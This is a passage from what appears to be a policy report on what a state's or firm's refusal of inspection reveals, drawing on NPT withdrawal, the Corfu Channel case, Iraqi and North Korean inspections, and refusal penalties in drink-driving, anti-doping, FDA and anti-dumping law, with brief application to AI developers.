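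At the end of December 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect at once, because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. This argument is ingenious but weak. The general law of treaties lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but no rule lets a state pause the notice period for nine and a half years. If the 1993 notice had lapsed, North Korea needed a new one and remained bound until at least 10 April 2003.

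The other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never settled whether North Korea has left it. At a meeting in 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that members didn't have to decide whether to display it. In 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Security Council demanded that the country retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the treaty.

One proposal to make this kind of exit less attractive is to hold a state responsible for what it did while it was a member. That is largely the law already, since withdrawing from a treaty releases a state from future duties but does not cancel the consequences of past breaches. The Security Council affirmed in Resolution 1887 (2009) that a state "remains responsible under international law" for NPT violations committed before it left. But those violations are difficult to prove once the inspectors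 have gone.

The other proposal, made in 2004 by a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General, deals with that difficulty. It recommended that a notice of withdrawal "should prompt immediate verification", ordered by the Security Council if necessary. During the three-month notice period, the Agency could request special inspections at once without new legal powers, because the state's safeguards agreement stays in force until the withdrawal takes effect. A state in North Korea's position would presumably refuse those inspections too, but it would then be adding a new procedural breach to its earlier ones while still a member.

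Pierre Goldschmidt, the former head of inspections, wanted the Security Council to go further and decide in advance how to treat a state that leaves after the Agency has found it in non-compliance. Nuclear material and equipment that the state acquired as a member would stay under safeguards permanently. He argued that governments can agree on a rule more easily before they know which friendly states it will affect.

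Many governments argue that exercising a legal right can't be a violation. Article X lets the withdrawing state make the judgement itself ("if it decides"), and members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, have resisted new conditions on withdrawal, which they see as an attempt to amend the treaty without following its amendment procedure. Some states may have joined only because they could leave. If every exit brought penalties, the right would mean little, and states might be more reluctant to join future treaties.

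This objection works against a rule that treats withdrawal itself as a violation, but not against liability for earlier breaches, which doesn't depend on the withdrawal. It also doesn't rule out treating the withdrawal as evidence of a violation. Investors may likewise be suspicious when a company dismisses its auditors the week before its accounts are due, even though the dismissal is lawful.

Withdrawal from a treaty can be better evidence of a state's plans than of past violations. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) notes that the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after deciding that they no longer served its security. Those exits were good evidence that it wanted to build weapons the treaties prohibited, but poor evidence that it had already been building them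 in secret. North Korea's withdrawal notice was stronger evidence of past violations because it came just after a demand to inspect two particular sites. The same distinction applies when drafting an exit clause for an AI treaty.

### The Corfu Channel case

International judges have had to decide how far they may infer a state's guilt when only that state could know the facts. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain sued Albania at the International Court of Justice. Britain could show that the mines were there, but any evidence of who had laid them, or who had watched them being laid, was on Albanian territory.

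In its judgment of April 1949, the Court held that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself make it responsible or shift the burden of proof. But because such control can make direct proof impossible for the victim, the Court allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt".

That standard is far higher than the balance of probabilities, which John Carlson recommends for nuclear safeguards. A refusal that raised the probability of a violation to 75% would meet Carlson's standard but fall well short of the Court's.

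Britain's main theory was that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, could not provide the certainty the Court required for so grave a charge. The Court never established who laid the mines, but it had better evidence that Albania must have known about them. Albania kept a close watch on the channel, and its coastal guns had fired towards British cruisers that May. Naval experts appointed by the Court tested what lookouts on the coast could see at night and concluded that the lookouts would have noticed minelayers at work in normal conditions. The Court held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to five, because Albania had known of the danger and had warned nobody.

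Albania's silence was only part of this reasoning. The judges relied on several independent facts that pointed to the same conclusion, and they made only the smaller claim that those facts could support. Similarly, an inspectorate that can't show that a state diverted uranium may still be able to show that the state must have known about material it failed to declare.

Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy had swept the channel without Albania's consent and cut loose 22 mines. Britain argued that it had to secure the evidence before somebody removed it. The Court unanimously found that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty. A state that suspects another of hiding evidence may ask a court to draw inferences from the concealment, but it may not enter the other's territory and take the evidence by force.

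Britain also withheld evidence. Albania claimed that the October voyage was a show of force, not an innocent passage, and the Court asked for the naval orders behind it. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders. The Court's Statute provides that "Formal note shall be taken of any refusal" but does not specify what the judges may conclude from one. The judges wrote that they could not draw any conclusions from this refusal "differing from those to which the actual events gave rise", and by 14 votes to two they found that the October voyage had not violated Albanian sovereignty.

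That restraint was reasonable because most navies would refuse to hand over their orders whatever the orders said, so the likelihood ratio was low. There was also direct evidence that the ships had sailed with their guns in the normal peacetime position. But much of that evidence came from officers of the navy that was withholding the orders. Britain won the point without having to produce them, so Albania could not use them to test the officers' account.

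## How often was a refusing state hiding something?

In a few disputes, outsiders eventually saw what a government had kept from them, usually because inspectors gained access and once because an army invaded. These cases can be used to check what other governments had concluded from the refusal. The clearest correct conclusion and the worst mistake were both about Iraq.

### Iraq in 1991

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and to admit inspectors to any site they chose. The IAEA was responsible for the nuclear work, and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, for the rest. In April Iraq first said it had no nuclear material or facilities to declare, then admitted to having some.

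Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near their main nuclear centre just after the first inspectors had left. American officials believed the equipment had gone to an army barracks at Abu Gharaib. Iraqi soldiers turned a nuclear team away from there on 23 June and again on 25 June. When they let the inspectors in on 26 June, the equipment was no longer there.

Iraq's ambassador defended the delay that evening, according to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991). He said that it was a religious holiday, that the bombing had destroyed the telephone system, and that nobody could visit a military site without special approval. He added that a government with something to hide would not have waited 80 days to move it. The British ambassador had said earlier in the meeting that the holiday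 did not seem to have slowed the crews removing the equipment. Belgium's ambassador saw grounds to presume that Iraq was hiding an ability to make nuclear explosive material, while Ecuador's declined to infer any motive.

Two days later the inspectors arrived unannounced at another camp. Thorne (1992) reports in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that two inspectors climbed a water tower while their colleagues argued at the gate, and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, many with their loads exposed. Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to stop the photography, according to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Sixth Meeting* (1991). The discs turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium by an electromagnetic method the United States had used in the Second World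 War.

*Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (IAEA, 1991) records that Iraq declared a large secret enrichment programme on 7 July 1991 and that the Agency's Board found it in non-compliance on 18 July. That September, inspectors found documents in Baghdad describing work on a nuclear bomb. Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for three days and nights because they refused to return the papers.

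Those who suspected concealment were right, but they had much more evidence than the refusal itself. They had photographs of the equipment, and they knew that crews were removing it while soldiers kept the inspectors out. An army with nothing to hide might well turn inspectors away on a holiday, but it would rarely empty the site at the same time.

### Iraq from 1998 to 2003

Iraq went on obstructing UNSCOM for years. In June 1996 it kept a team out of five Republican Guard sites, citing national security, according to Reuters' *Iraq agrees to grant United Nations arms experts immediate access*. Zanders and colleagues report that inspectors sometimes waited weeks to enter a site and then found the relevant items gone. Until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq also denied having had an offensive biological weapons programme.

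In 1998 Iraq and UNSCOM argued over access to presidential sites, and Iraq then stopped cooperating altogether. The inspectors left in December, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and Iraq never let UNSCOM return. UN weapons inspections did not resume for almost four years.

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the State Department's analysts dissented on the nuclear part. The following month the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441* gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply". It held that Iraq was already in material breach, particularly by failing to cooperate with inspectors. False statements or omissions in a new declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach. Iraq could therefore face the resolution's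 "serious consequences" for a procedural breach, even if nobody found a weapon.

Iraq let the inspectors back in that November. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, met no procedural obstruction, according to Zanders and colleagues. By mid-February 2003 it had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites and had found only a small number of empty chemical munitions, according to UN News' *No illicit weapons found so far* (2003). But Iraq still could not account for many weapons it had once possessed, which it said it had destroyed in 1991.

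Hans Blix, who now led UNMOVIC, treated the gap as a reason to withhold confidence. In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, given after the invasion, he recalled warning against equating "not accounted for" with "existing". Without evidence of what had happened to the items, he thought there were no grounds for lifting sanctions, but he also could not say that Iraq was armed. This was in effect an unable-to-verify finding. He came closest to concluding that Iraq still had weapons in the case of anthrax, where his staff had strong indications that Iraq had not destroyed all its stock in 1991, but he went through the evidence with his scientists and decided that it was not compelling.

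After the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, searched for the weapons and questioned captured officials. Its *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) concluded that in 1991 Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme. Iraq had apparently destroyed its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, though the evidence was incomplete. The team found some old chemical munitions but no stockpile.

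Iraq had still hidden a good deal. Its intelligence service ran undeclared laboratories that tested poisons on people, and its officials knowingly gave the UN false information about biological agents. Its Al Samoud 2 missile exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres, though Iraq had declared it and was destroying it when the war began. Iraq had committed many procedural breaches and some substantive violations, but it did not have the stockpiles that other governments had inferred.

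In 2006 the CIA reviewed its mistake on Iraq, in a report since declassified and available from the National Security Archive (2013). It found that analysts had spent too little time considering that Iraq might have changed, and that what it was saying by the end of 1995 was mostly accurate. "Deceptions were perpetrated and detected, but the reasons for those deceptions were misread," the reviewers wrote. They added, in a passage quoted by Time, that Iraq's habit of "cheat and retreat" had made its later assertions hard to accept.

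Each confession made Iraq's next denial less believable. In 1995, for example, Iraq admitted that it had hidden Scud-type missiles but said it had since destroyed them. The UN could not verify the claim at the time, because Iraq had destroyed the missiles secretly, and it responded with more intrusive inspections. The Survey Group later found no evidence that the claim was false. Like a developer whose test really did crash, Iraq had no easy way to prove that it was telling the truth.

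By early 2003 the governments preparing for war also had newer evidence from inspections, which had found no stockpiles, but they gave it too little weight. Suppose an observer was 80% sure that Iraq had stockpiles and thought that 400 inspections would have a 50% chance of missing them. Finding nothing should have lowered the observer's confidence to 67%. That was still too high to clear Iraq, but Iraq was now admitting inspectors, so further searches could have lowered it again.

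### A ship and a tunnel

In July 1993 American officials told China that one of its container ships, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for mustard gas and nerve agents to Iran. China said it had checked and the chemicals were not on board. It would not let Americans board the ship at sea, regarding this as a violation of its sovereignty. American warships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe*, which waited in international waters for about three weeks because Gulf ports would not admit it.

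China did accept a search in port by a third country. Saudi officials, advised by American experts, searched the cargo at Dammam and announced on 4 September that the chemicals were not there. The United States said it had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources, and declined to apologise.

No agreement gave Americans the right to board the *Yinhe*, so China's refusal to let them board at sea was weak evidence of guilt. Its acceptance of the Saudi search was better evidence of innocence. A guilty government might have accepted in the hope of dumping the cargo first, but that would have been difficult with the American navy watching.

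In August 1998 American newspapers reported that intelligence agencies had seen a huge tunnel excavation at Kumchang-ri in North Korea and suspected it was for a secret reactor or a plant for separating plutonium. Either would have broken the 1994 Agreed Framework, under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. North Korea said the site was civilian and the accusation was an insult. It would let Americans inspect the site, but wanted $300 million in compensation if they were wrong.

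After months of bargaining, the two governments agreed in March 1999 that North Korea would allow repeated visits and the United States would provide several hundred thousand tonnes of food and help with growing potatoes. American officials denied that the food was payment for access. A team visited that May and found a large, unfinished and empty tunnel complex. The State Department concluded that it contained neither a reactor nor a plutonium plant, and that its layout was poorly suited to either. A second visit a year later revealed nothing new.

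North Korea had nine months to remove equipment, but it could not easily have changed the shape of the tunnels, so the finding was fairly strong. It was much weaker evidence about the rest of the country. During the same period North Korea was obtaining centrifuge technology from Pakistan, and in 2010 it showed American visitors a uranium enrichment plant. The Americans were right to suspect that North Korea had not given up on nuclear weapons, although they were wrong about the tunnels.

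Bargaining for access also makes a refusal less informative. If an innocent government can get concessions in return for a visit to an empty tunnel, it has a reason to refuse the first request and perhaps to dig another tunnel.

### Why the record gives no likelihood ratio

The table includes the four cases above and two discussed earlier, North Korea's suspected waste sites in 1992 and 1993 and the bombed building at Dair Alzour in Syria.

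| Case | What the state withheld | Stated reason | What others concluded | What they later learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Entry to two army camps | Holiday, broken telephones, military site | It was hiding uranium enrichment | It was |
| North Korea, 1992–93 | Two suspected waste sites | Military sites | It had probably hidden plutonium | Inspectors never saw the sites; North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
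| *Yinhe*, 1993 | Boarding by Americans at sea | Sovereignty | The ship carried chemical weapons ingredients | It did not |
| Kumchang-ri, 1998–99 | Free access to a tunnel | Civilian site, insulting accusation | It hid a reactor or plutonium plant | The tunnel was empty |
| Iraq, 1998–2003 | Presidential sites, then all inspections until November 2002 | Sovereignty, national security, spying by inspectors | It had chemical and biological stockpiles | It had no stockpiles, but had lied and broken lesser rules |
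| Syria, from 2008 | Return to Dair Alzour and visits to linked sites | Military sites | The building was very likely a reactor | Uranium found at a linked site supports this |

The suspicion was right or probably right in three cases and wrong on the main point in three. We can't conclude from six famous disputes that refusing states are guilty half the time. They are an even weaker basis for a likelihood ratio, which compares how often guilty and innocent states refuse, because the table contains no states that agreed to an inspection.

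The same three guilty and three innocent refusers can yield very different likelihood ratios, depending on how many innocent governments inspectors asked for access. Suppose inspectors asked four guilty governments and three refused, a rate of 75%. If they also asked six innocent governments and three refused, the innocent rate would be 50% and the likelihood ratio 1.5. If they asked 300 innocent governments and three refused, the innocent rate would be 1% and the ratio 75.

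South Africa is one of the missing states. It secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and disclosed this in 1993. It then let the IAEA go wherever it asked, and the Agency found no sign that any bombs remained. Like Iraq, South Africa had got rid of its weapons without witnesses, but it wanted the world to believe they were gone.

Suspicion also determined which places inspectors asked to see. American officials had photographs of Abu Gharaib before any refusal. If such evidence had already made guilt 50% likely in a typical case, and half the refusers later proved guilty, the refusals would have added no evidence of guilt. If the earlier figure was only 20%, the same outcome would suggest that guilty states were four times as likely to refuse as innocent ones. Nobody recorded those earlier probabilities, and officials who try to reconstruct them now already know how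 each case ended.

Some refusals are never resolved, and Iran's current one has not been. North Korea's entry in the table is also incomplete, because the plutonium for its 2006 test could have come from fuel it reprocessed later. Adding four unresolved cases would raise the share of states that were hiding something to seven in ten if all four were guilty, or lower it to three in ten if none were. The unresolved cases may lean toward guilt, since a state that hides its weapons well is less likely to be caught.

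### Why an innocent state may refuse

An unarmed state may want its enemies to think it could be armed. The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström analysed this in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008). In their model, a small power secretly decides whether to seek weapons of mass destruction, and only it knows whether it has succeeded. It can admit inspectors, who would reveal the truth, or keep them out. A big power then decides whether to attack. The argument depends on weapons being a deterrent, so that a big power might attack a state it knew to be unarmed but hold back if it was unsure.

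A simplified example shows why every state might refuse. Suppose a big power gains 4 from attacking an unarmed state and loses 10 from attacking an armed one. Thirty of 100 small states are armed, and all 100 refuse inspection. An attack is then worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.2 on average, so the big power does not attack. If inspectors visited every state, the 70 unarmed states would lose their protection. The armed states also refuse, because revealing banned weapons would bring sanctions. Guilty and innocent states refuse equally often, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

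Baliga and Sjöström also found that ambiguity about whether a state has weapons can substitute for having them. A state that can bluff has less reason to arm, so the big power may be better off tolerating some refusals. Forcing every state to reveal whether it is armed could lead some of them to acquire weapons.

Saddam Hussein gave much the same explanation after his capture. Charles Duelfer, who led the Survey Group, reported that Saddam had purposely given an ambiguous impression to deter Iran, according to the Acronym Institute. The ambiguity may have restrained Iran, but it also helped the American government make the case for an invasion, which is the opposite of what the model assumes about a big power.

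There are also reasons to doubt this explanation. Iraq kept telling the UN that it had no weapons, which doesn't fit well with a bluff, and a prisoner might claim to have been bluffing in order to look cunning. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) that Iraq's leaders struggled to reveal their past cheating without inviting more punishment, and to control what their subordinates did. Blix thought Iraq may have been deliberately ambiguous, but found it peculiar that it would keep this up until foreign troops occupied the country. He also suspected that pride played a part. In the 1990s, he said, Iraqis had quibbled over whether five or ten inspectors could enter a house that turned out to be empty.

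A state with no wish to bluff may refuse inspections because it fears what else the inspectors will learn. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman assume that two rivals would both save money by limiting their arms, but that each would cheat if nobody was watching. The rivals therefore need monitoring, which may also reveal where the other side's forces are and how to defeat them. An agreement works only if some level of monitoring reveals enough to catch cheating but not enough to make an attack attractive. Where no such level exists, a state will refuse the necessary inspections even if it would have kept its promises.

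Iraq after the Gulf War is one of their main examples. UNSCOM had to investigate the security services that protected Saddam from coups and assassins, because they were also involved in concealing Iraq's weapons. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on those services. Bombing the previous month had struck some of the services' buildings. Iraq's complaints about spying therefore had some basis, though they were also convenient. Iran's reluctance to reveal the location of its uranium after being bombed fits the same argument.

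The two models imply different reactions to a narrower inspection. A state worried about exposing its defences should accept inspectors who can report only whether a banned weapon is present, while a bluffing state should refuse them because it wants to hide whether it has the weapon. Refusing even a narrow inspection is therefore stronger evidence of a violation when a state has no one to bluff than when it is weak and has a dangerous neighbour.

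### The case for looking harder

A state may have innocent motives for refusing inspection, so a refusal can justify sending more inspectors without justifying war. The more harm a response does, the stronger the evidence it requires. Suppose an undetected arsenal would do 100 units of harm, and either closer inspection or war would prevent that harm, but inspection would itself do 8 units of harm and war 80. Inspection is then worthwhile once the probability of an arsenal passes 8%, and war only once it passes 80%. A refusal with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises a 5% suspicion to about 10%, which is enough to justify inspection but far too low to justify war.

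Inspections in Iraq were useful both when it had a weapons programme and when it did not. The Iraq Survey Group judged that aggressive UN inspections after the Gulf War had forced Saddam to admit to his nuclear programme and to destroy or surrender parts of it. In 2003, inspections were the best available way to discover that the suspected stockpiles did not exist. Iraq had given UNMOVIC the names of people who had transported or destroyed the old weapons, and Blix thought that interviewing them was the most promising way forward, but the invasion ended that work.

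However, closer inspection has no natural stopping point. Åke Sellström, a former chief inspector, writes in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* that UNSCOM could never guarantee that Iraq had fully disarmed. He points out that a handful of missiles filled with nerve agent or anthrax would have mattered militarily, and inspectors could not rule out so few. Governments that send inspectors therefore need to decide beforehand how much doubt they can accept. Otherwise the accused state may conclude that no amount of cooperation will satisfy them.

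More intrusive inspections also give innocent states more to fear. Blix tried to reduce this problem by telling his teams not to humiliate, harass or provoke the Iraqis, and Iraq never denied them access. That was probably due more to the American and British forces gathering nearby than to the inspectors' conduct.

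## Does punishing refusal as harshly as failure stop people refusing?

Arms control has produced too few refusals to show whether penalties prevent them. Traffic police, sports testers, drug inspectors and trade officials deal with far more, and their rules are based on the principle that people who expect to fail will refuse if refusing carries a lighter penalty than failing.

The penalty for refusing a test can be lower than the penalty for failing it and still deter refusal, because refusing doesn't always prevent a conviction. Suppose a drink-driving conviction carries a penalty of 10 units. Courts convict 90% of drivers who fail a breath test, and 50% of drunk drivers who refuse one, on other evidence such as a police officer's account. A drunk driver who takes the test then faces an expected penalty of 9 units, and one who refuses faces 5 plus the penalty for refusing. Any refusal penalty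 above 4 makes the test the better choice. If courts could never convict without a test result, the refusal penalty would have to exceed 9.

### Drivers who refuse a breath test

Every American state has an implied consent law, under which anyone who drives agrees in advance to an alcohol test if the police suspect drunkenness. *Breath Test Refusal Rates in the United States* (Namuswe, Coleman and Berning, 2014) found that in the average state 24% of drivers asked to take the test refused in 2011, up from 19% in 1987. Rates ranged from 1% in Puerto Rico, which the paper counted with the states, to 82% in Florida. Many states kept no record of drivers who took the test and passed, which makes refusals look more common than they are.

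New Hampshire is about to try punishing refusal as harshly as failure. Police there made 658 arrests for impaired driving between 1 January and 11 March 2026, and 494 of those drivers refused testing, according to the City of Rochester (2026). A first refusal currently brings a six-month licence suspension, while a first conviction brings a suspension of at least nine months and a $500 fine. *Penalties Increased for Refusing Breathalyzer Test* (2026) reports that the chair of the state's House criminal justice committee called refusing a "rational economic choice". From January 2027, a first refusal will also bring a nine-month suspension, according to NHPR's *Refusing a breathalyzer test in NH will bring a longer license suspension* (2026).

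A driver who refuses and is not convicted still avoids the fine and the criminal record. The legislature gave refusers one reason to plead guilty, which is that courts may then cancel up to 180 days of the refusal suspension (Tracy, 2026, *Ayotte Signs Bill Closing ‘DWI’ Loophole For Breath Refusal on Jan. 1*).

Comparisons between states give the principle some support. Jones, Joksch and Wiliszowski (1991), in *Implied Consent Refusal Impact*, collected 1987 refusal rates from 40 states. The feature of the law most consistently associated with low rates was a "hard" suspension, during which a refuser could not get a restricted licence for purposes such as driving to work. They also studied four states in detail, two chosen for high refusal rates and two for low ones.

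| State | Suspension for a first refusal | Suspension for a first conviction | Restricted licence after refusing? | Drivers who refused in 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 180 days | 180 days | No | 3% |
| California | 180 days | 180 days | No | 8% |
| Missouri | 365 days | 30 days | Sometimes | 29% |
| Illinois | 180 days | 365 days | Sometimes | 31% |

Under Missouri law, drivers lost their licence for twelve times as long for refusing a test as for a first conviction, yet 29% of those asked to take one still refused. One reason may be that a conviction could also mean jail. Every state allowed a jail sentence for a first drink-driving offence, but only Alaska allowed one for refusing. Another reason may be that drivers didn't know the penalties. Missouri refusers told Jones and colleagues in discussion groups that they probably would have taken the test if they had known them.

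The statistics behind the 40-state comparison are weak. Jones and colleagues tested so many combinations of factors that they warned readers not to take the usual significance levels at face value, and some effects depended on a few states.

Rhode Island had the highest refusal rate in that comparison, at 71%. The ACLU of Rhode Island's *Blurred Vision* (2006) objected that lenient refusal penalties could not explain this, since the state's were typical of the country or harsher. But it added that Rhode Island's penalties for drunk driving were also harsher than most, and a driver's choice depends on the difference between the two. In 1987 a convicted driver there had to post a large bond and might pay up to $5,400 a year for insurance, while a refuser risked a 90-day suspension and a fine of at most $700.

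*Breath Test Refusals in DWI Enforcement* (Zwicker, Hedlund and Northrup, 2005), a later study, tested whether making refusal a crime reduces it. In 2001, refusal rates averaged 17.6% in states that treated refusal as a criminal offence and 26% in the rest, but only eight states treated it that way and the difference was not statistically significant. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now cites the study as showing that refusals appear to be rarer where refusing has worse consequences than failing, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

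Zwicker and colleagues also interviewed police, prosecutors and defence lawyers in five states, and found that some drivers refused the test when they should have taken it, while others took it when they should have refused. Three quarters of those who refused in Connecticut were first-time offenders, who would have been better off taking the test and failing it. In Oklahoma, everyone interviewed thought refusing benefited any offender, yet most first-time offenders reportedly took the test. Repeat offenders there usually refused, and in many states they refused more often than first-time offenders. They may have learned the rules, but they also had more to lose from another conviction.

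*Breath Test Refusals and Their Effect on DWI Prosecutions* (Jones and Nichols, 2012) compared five local courts. The two with the highest conviction rates were in Minnesota and Nebraska, where refusing a test had the same consequences as a drink-driving conviction. Those two states also had the lowest refusal rates of the five, at 13% and 6% in 2005. But both courts also prosecuted a very high share of arrested drivers, so equal penalties may not fully explain these results.

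Refusing the test often seemed to give drivers little protection from conviction. In three of the five places, courts convicted refusers about as often as drivers who took the test, and in Minnesota they convicted refusers more often. Refusers were much less likely to be convicted only in King County, Washington. The comparison may understate how much refusing helped, because repeat offenders refuse more often in many states, and courts in two of the five places were more likely to convict repeat offenders than first-time offenders.

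Evidence from a single place over time is more convincing, since the drivers and the record-keeping stay roughly the same. *Drunk driving policies and breath test refusal in Taiwan* (2023) used an interrupted time-series analysis to compare refusal trends before and after reforms made between 2007 and 2020. When the government raised only the penalties for drunk driving, refusals rose at once and stayed higher. When it raised the penalties for refusing, refusals fell at once, but whether they stayed down depended on how severe the drunk-driving penalties were. A government that keeps raising the penalty for failing the test therefore has to keep raising the penalty for refusing it.

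Some American police make refusing an alcohol test nearly pointless by getting a warrant from a judge and taking a blood sample, by force if necessary. According to NHTSA, Hedlund and Beirness studied these warrants in Arizona, Michigan, Oregon and Utah in 2007 and found that they may reduce refusals and lead to more guilty pleas, fewer trials and more convictions. The blood sample also shows whether the driver who refused was over the limit, whereas weapons inspectors seldom learn what a refusing state was hiding.

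### Athletes who refuse to give a sample

Sport has made the penalties for refusing and failing a drug test nearly equal. Most international sports follow the World Anti-Doping Code, and Article 2.3 makes it a violation to evade a tester, or to refuse or fail to give a sample "without compelling justification". Under the 2021 Code, which a revised version replaces on 1 January 2027, the standard ban for refusing is four years, the same as for testing positive for a steroid.

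Only the starting penalties are equal. An athlete who tests positive can get the ban reduced to two years by showing that the doping was unintentional, and further if the source was, for example, a contaminated supplement. An athlete who refuses has no test result to explain in this way, and the ban is normally at least two years, even in exceptional circumstances. An athlete who is clean, or who took something by accident, is therefore better off giving the sample.

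A cheat who has some hope of passing also has a reason to take the test. If failing and refusing both bring a four-year ban, an athlete with a 70% chance of testing positive faces an expected ban of 2.8 years by taking the test and four years by refusing. Refusing doesn't shorten the ban for someone certain to fail, though sponsors may object less to a refusal than to steroid use. Such an athlete might prefer not to answer the door, since missed tests fall under a separate rule that punishes them only when they accumulate.

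A tribunal can ban an athlete for refusing a test without deciding whether the athlete doped. In this report's terms, the Code punishes a procedural breach as severely as a substantive violation.

The case of Sun Yang, a Chinese swimmer who had won three Olympic gold medals, shows how judges test an excuse. On the night of 4 September 2018, a team of three came to his home to collect blood and urine for FINA, then swimming's world federation. Sun gave blood, then objected that the two assistants lacked proper credentials and that one had been taking pictures of him. He never gave urine, and after hours of argument a security guard used a hammer to break the container holding the blood so that the team could not take the sample away.

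FINA's own doping panel sided with Sun in January 2019, ruling that the team had not identified itself properly and so the test had never validly begun. The World Anti-Doping Agency appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, sport's highest tribunal. In February 2020 the court found that the team's papers had met the written standard and banned Sun. The ban was eight years long because he had already served a short ban for an earlier violation.

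The arbitrators considered more than the papers. They distinguished between questioning a tester's accreditation while leaving the samples intact and destroying the samples so that nobody could test them. Sun could have written his objections on the form, let the blood go to the laboratory and argued afterwards that the result was invalid. An athlete with a sincere complaint about procedure loses little by doing this. Sun's decision to prevent any testing, despite the officer in charge warning him of the consequences, counted heavily against him.

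The Swiss Federal Supreme Court threw out this decision in December 2020 because the presiding arbitrator had posted offensive remarks about Chinese people on Twitter. A new panel also found a violation and in June 2021 set the ban at four years and three months. Nobody tested the blood, so neither panel found that Sun had doped that night.

### Factories that turn inspectors away

American drug law classes a drug as adulterated whether its factory refuses an inspection or fails one. Since 2012, this has applied, even if the drug is pure, when the factory's owner "delays, denies, or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit entry or inspection". The law also deems a drug adulterated if the factory's methods fall short of good manufacturing practice, so a manager who expects inspectors to find dirty equipment can't avoid that classification by refusing them entry. Selling an adulterated drug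 is illegal, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop it at the border.

The word "delays" could apply to many innocent factories, so the FDA has published guidance on what it will accept as a reasonable explanation. A company may keep an inspector out of a sterile room until the inspector puts on the gown its written procedures require. It may object to photographs if light would damage the product. But it may not leave the inspector in a conference room for an unreasonable time without documents, or send the workers home and say the factory isn't making anything that day.

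The acceptable explanations refer to a specific fact that an inspector can check and still let the inspection continue in some form. Sun's complaint about credentials was specific enough, but the way he acted on it left nothing to inspect.

The FDA's approach takes less work than investigating the medicine itself, because the agency doesn't have to show that anything was wrong with it, or even that it suspected a fault. This is an extreme presumption of noncompliance, because a company can't rebut it with laboratory tests of the pills.

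### Exporters that don't answer questions

The US Department of Commerce is in a position closer to a treaty inspectorate's, because it can't compel companies abroad to hand over their records. It needs those records to calculate an extra duty when American manufacturers complain that a foreign competitor is dumping, or selling in the United States below a fair price.

In dumping cases, the US Commerce Department applies a rule called *adverse facts available*. If a company withholds information, misses deadlines or supplies figures that officials can't verify, Commerce fills the gap with facts from elsewhere. If the company also failed to cooperate to the best of its ability, Commerce may choose the facts that hurt the company most, such as the highest dumping rate that the American complainants alleged. In its official explanation of the 1994 law, the administration said the purpose was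 to ensure that nobody gets a better result by not cooperating.

The difference in duties can be enormous. In its 2012 decision on Chinese solar cells, Commerce set dumping duties of about 18% for Trina and 32% for Suntech, the two companies whose records it examined. Another 59 companies that had shown they were independent of the Chinese government got about 26%, and all remaining Chinese producers got 250%, a rate based on adverse facts. In a 2016 case about subsidies to South Korean steelmakers, Hyundai Steel got a duty of about 4%, while POSCO got almost 60% after Commerce found it had not reported everything it should have.

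These rates are weak evidence of what the uncooperative companies had done. Since 2015 the law has expressly allowed Commerce to set them without estimating what the duty would have been if the company had cooperated. A rate chosen for its severity is closer to a fine than to an inference. That may be a reasonable way to get questionnaires answered, but it would be a mistake to quote the 250% as evidence of how heavily Chinese companies were dumping.

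These cases also don't show how many companies cooperate because of the rule. Companies with good records have a reason to cooperate whatever the penalty for refusing, and those with terrible records may decide that answering would be expensive and end almost as badly as refusing.

### What carries over to states and AI developers

The principle should apply to governments and companies at least as well as to drivers. A driver has to decide at the roadside, perhaps drunk and with little idea of the penalties, whereas a government or an AI developer has lawyers and time, so it is more likely to notice when refusing carries a lighter penalty than failing. In that respect, governments and developers resemble the repeat offenders in Oklahoma more than the first-time offenders in Connecticut.

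It is hard to make the penalty for refusing an inspection as severe as the penalty for failing one. For a government caught with a secret nuclear weapons programme, failing could mean crippling sanctions or an attack. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that refuses can lose its vote, which is a much lighter penalty, and no treaty body is likely to threaten war over refusing an inspection. The Taiwanese result suggests that governments which increase only the punishment for having banned weapons may get more refusals.

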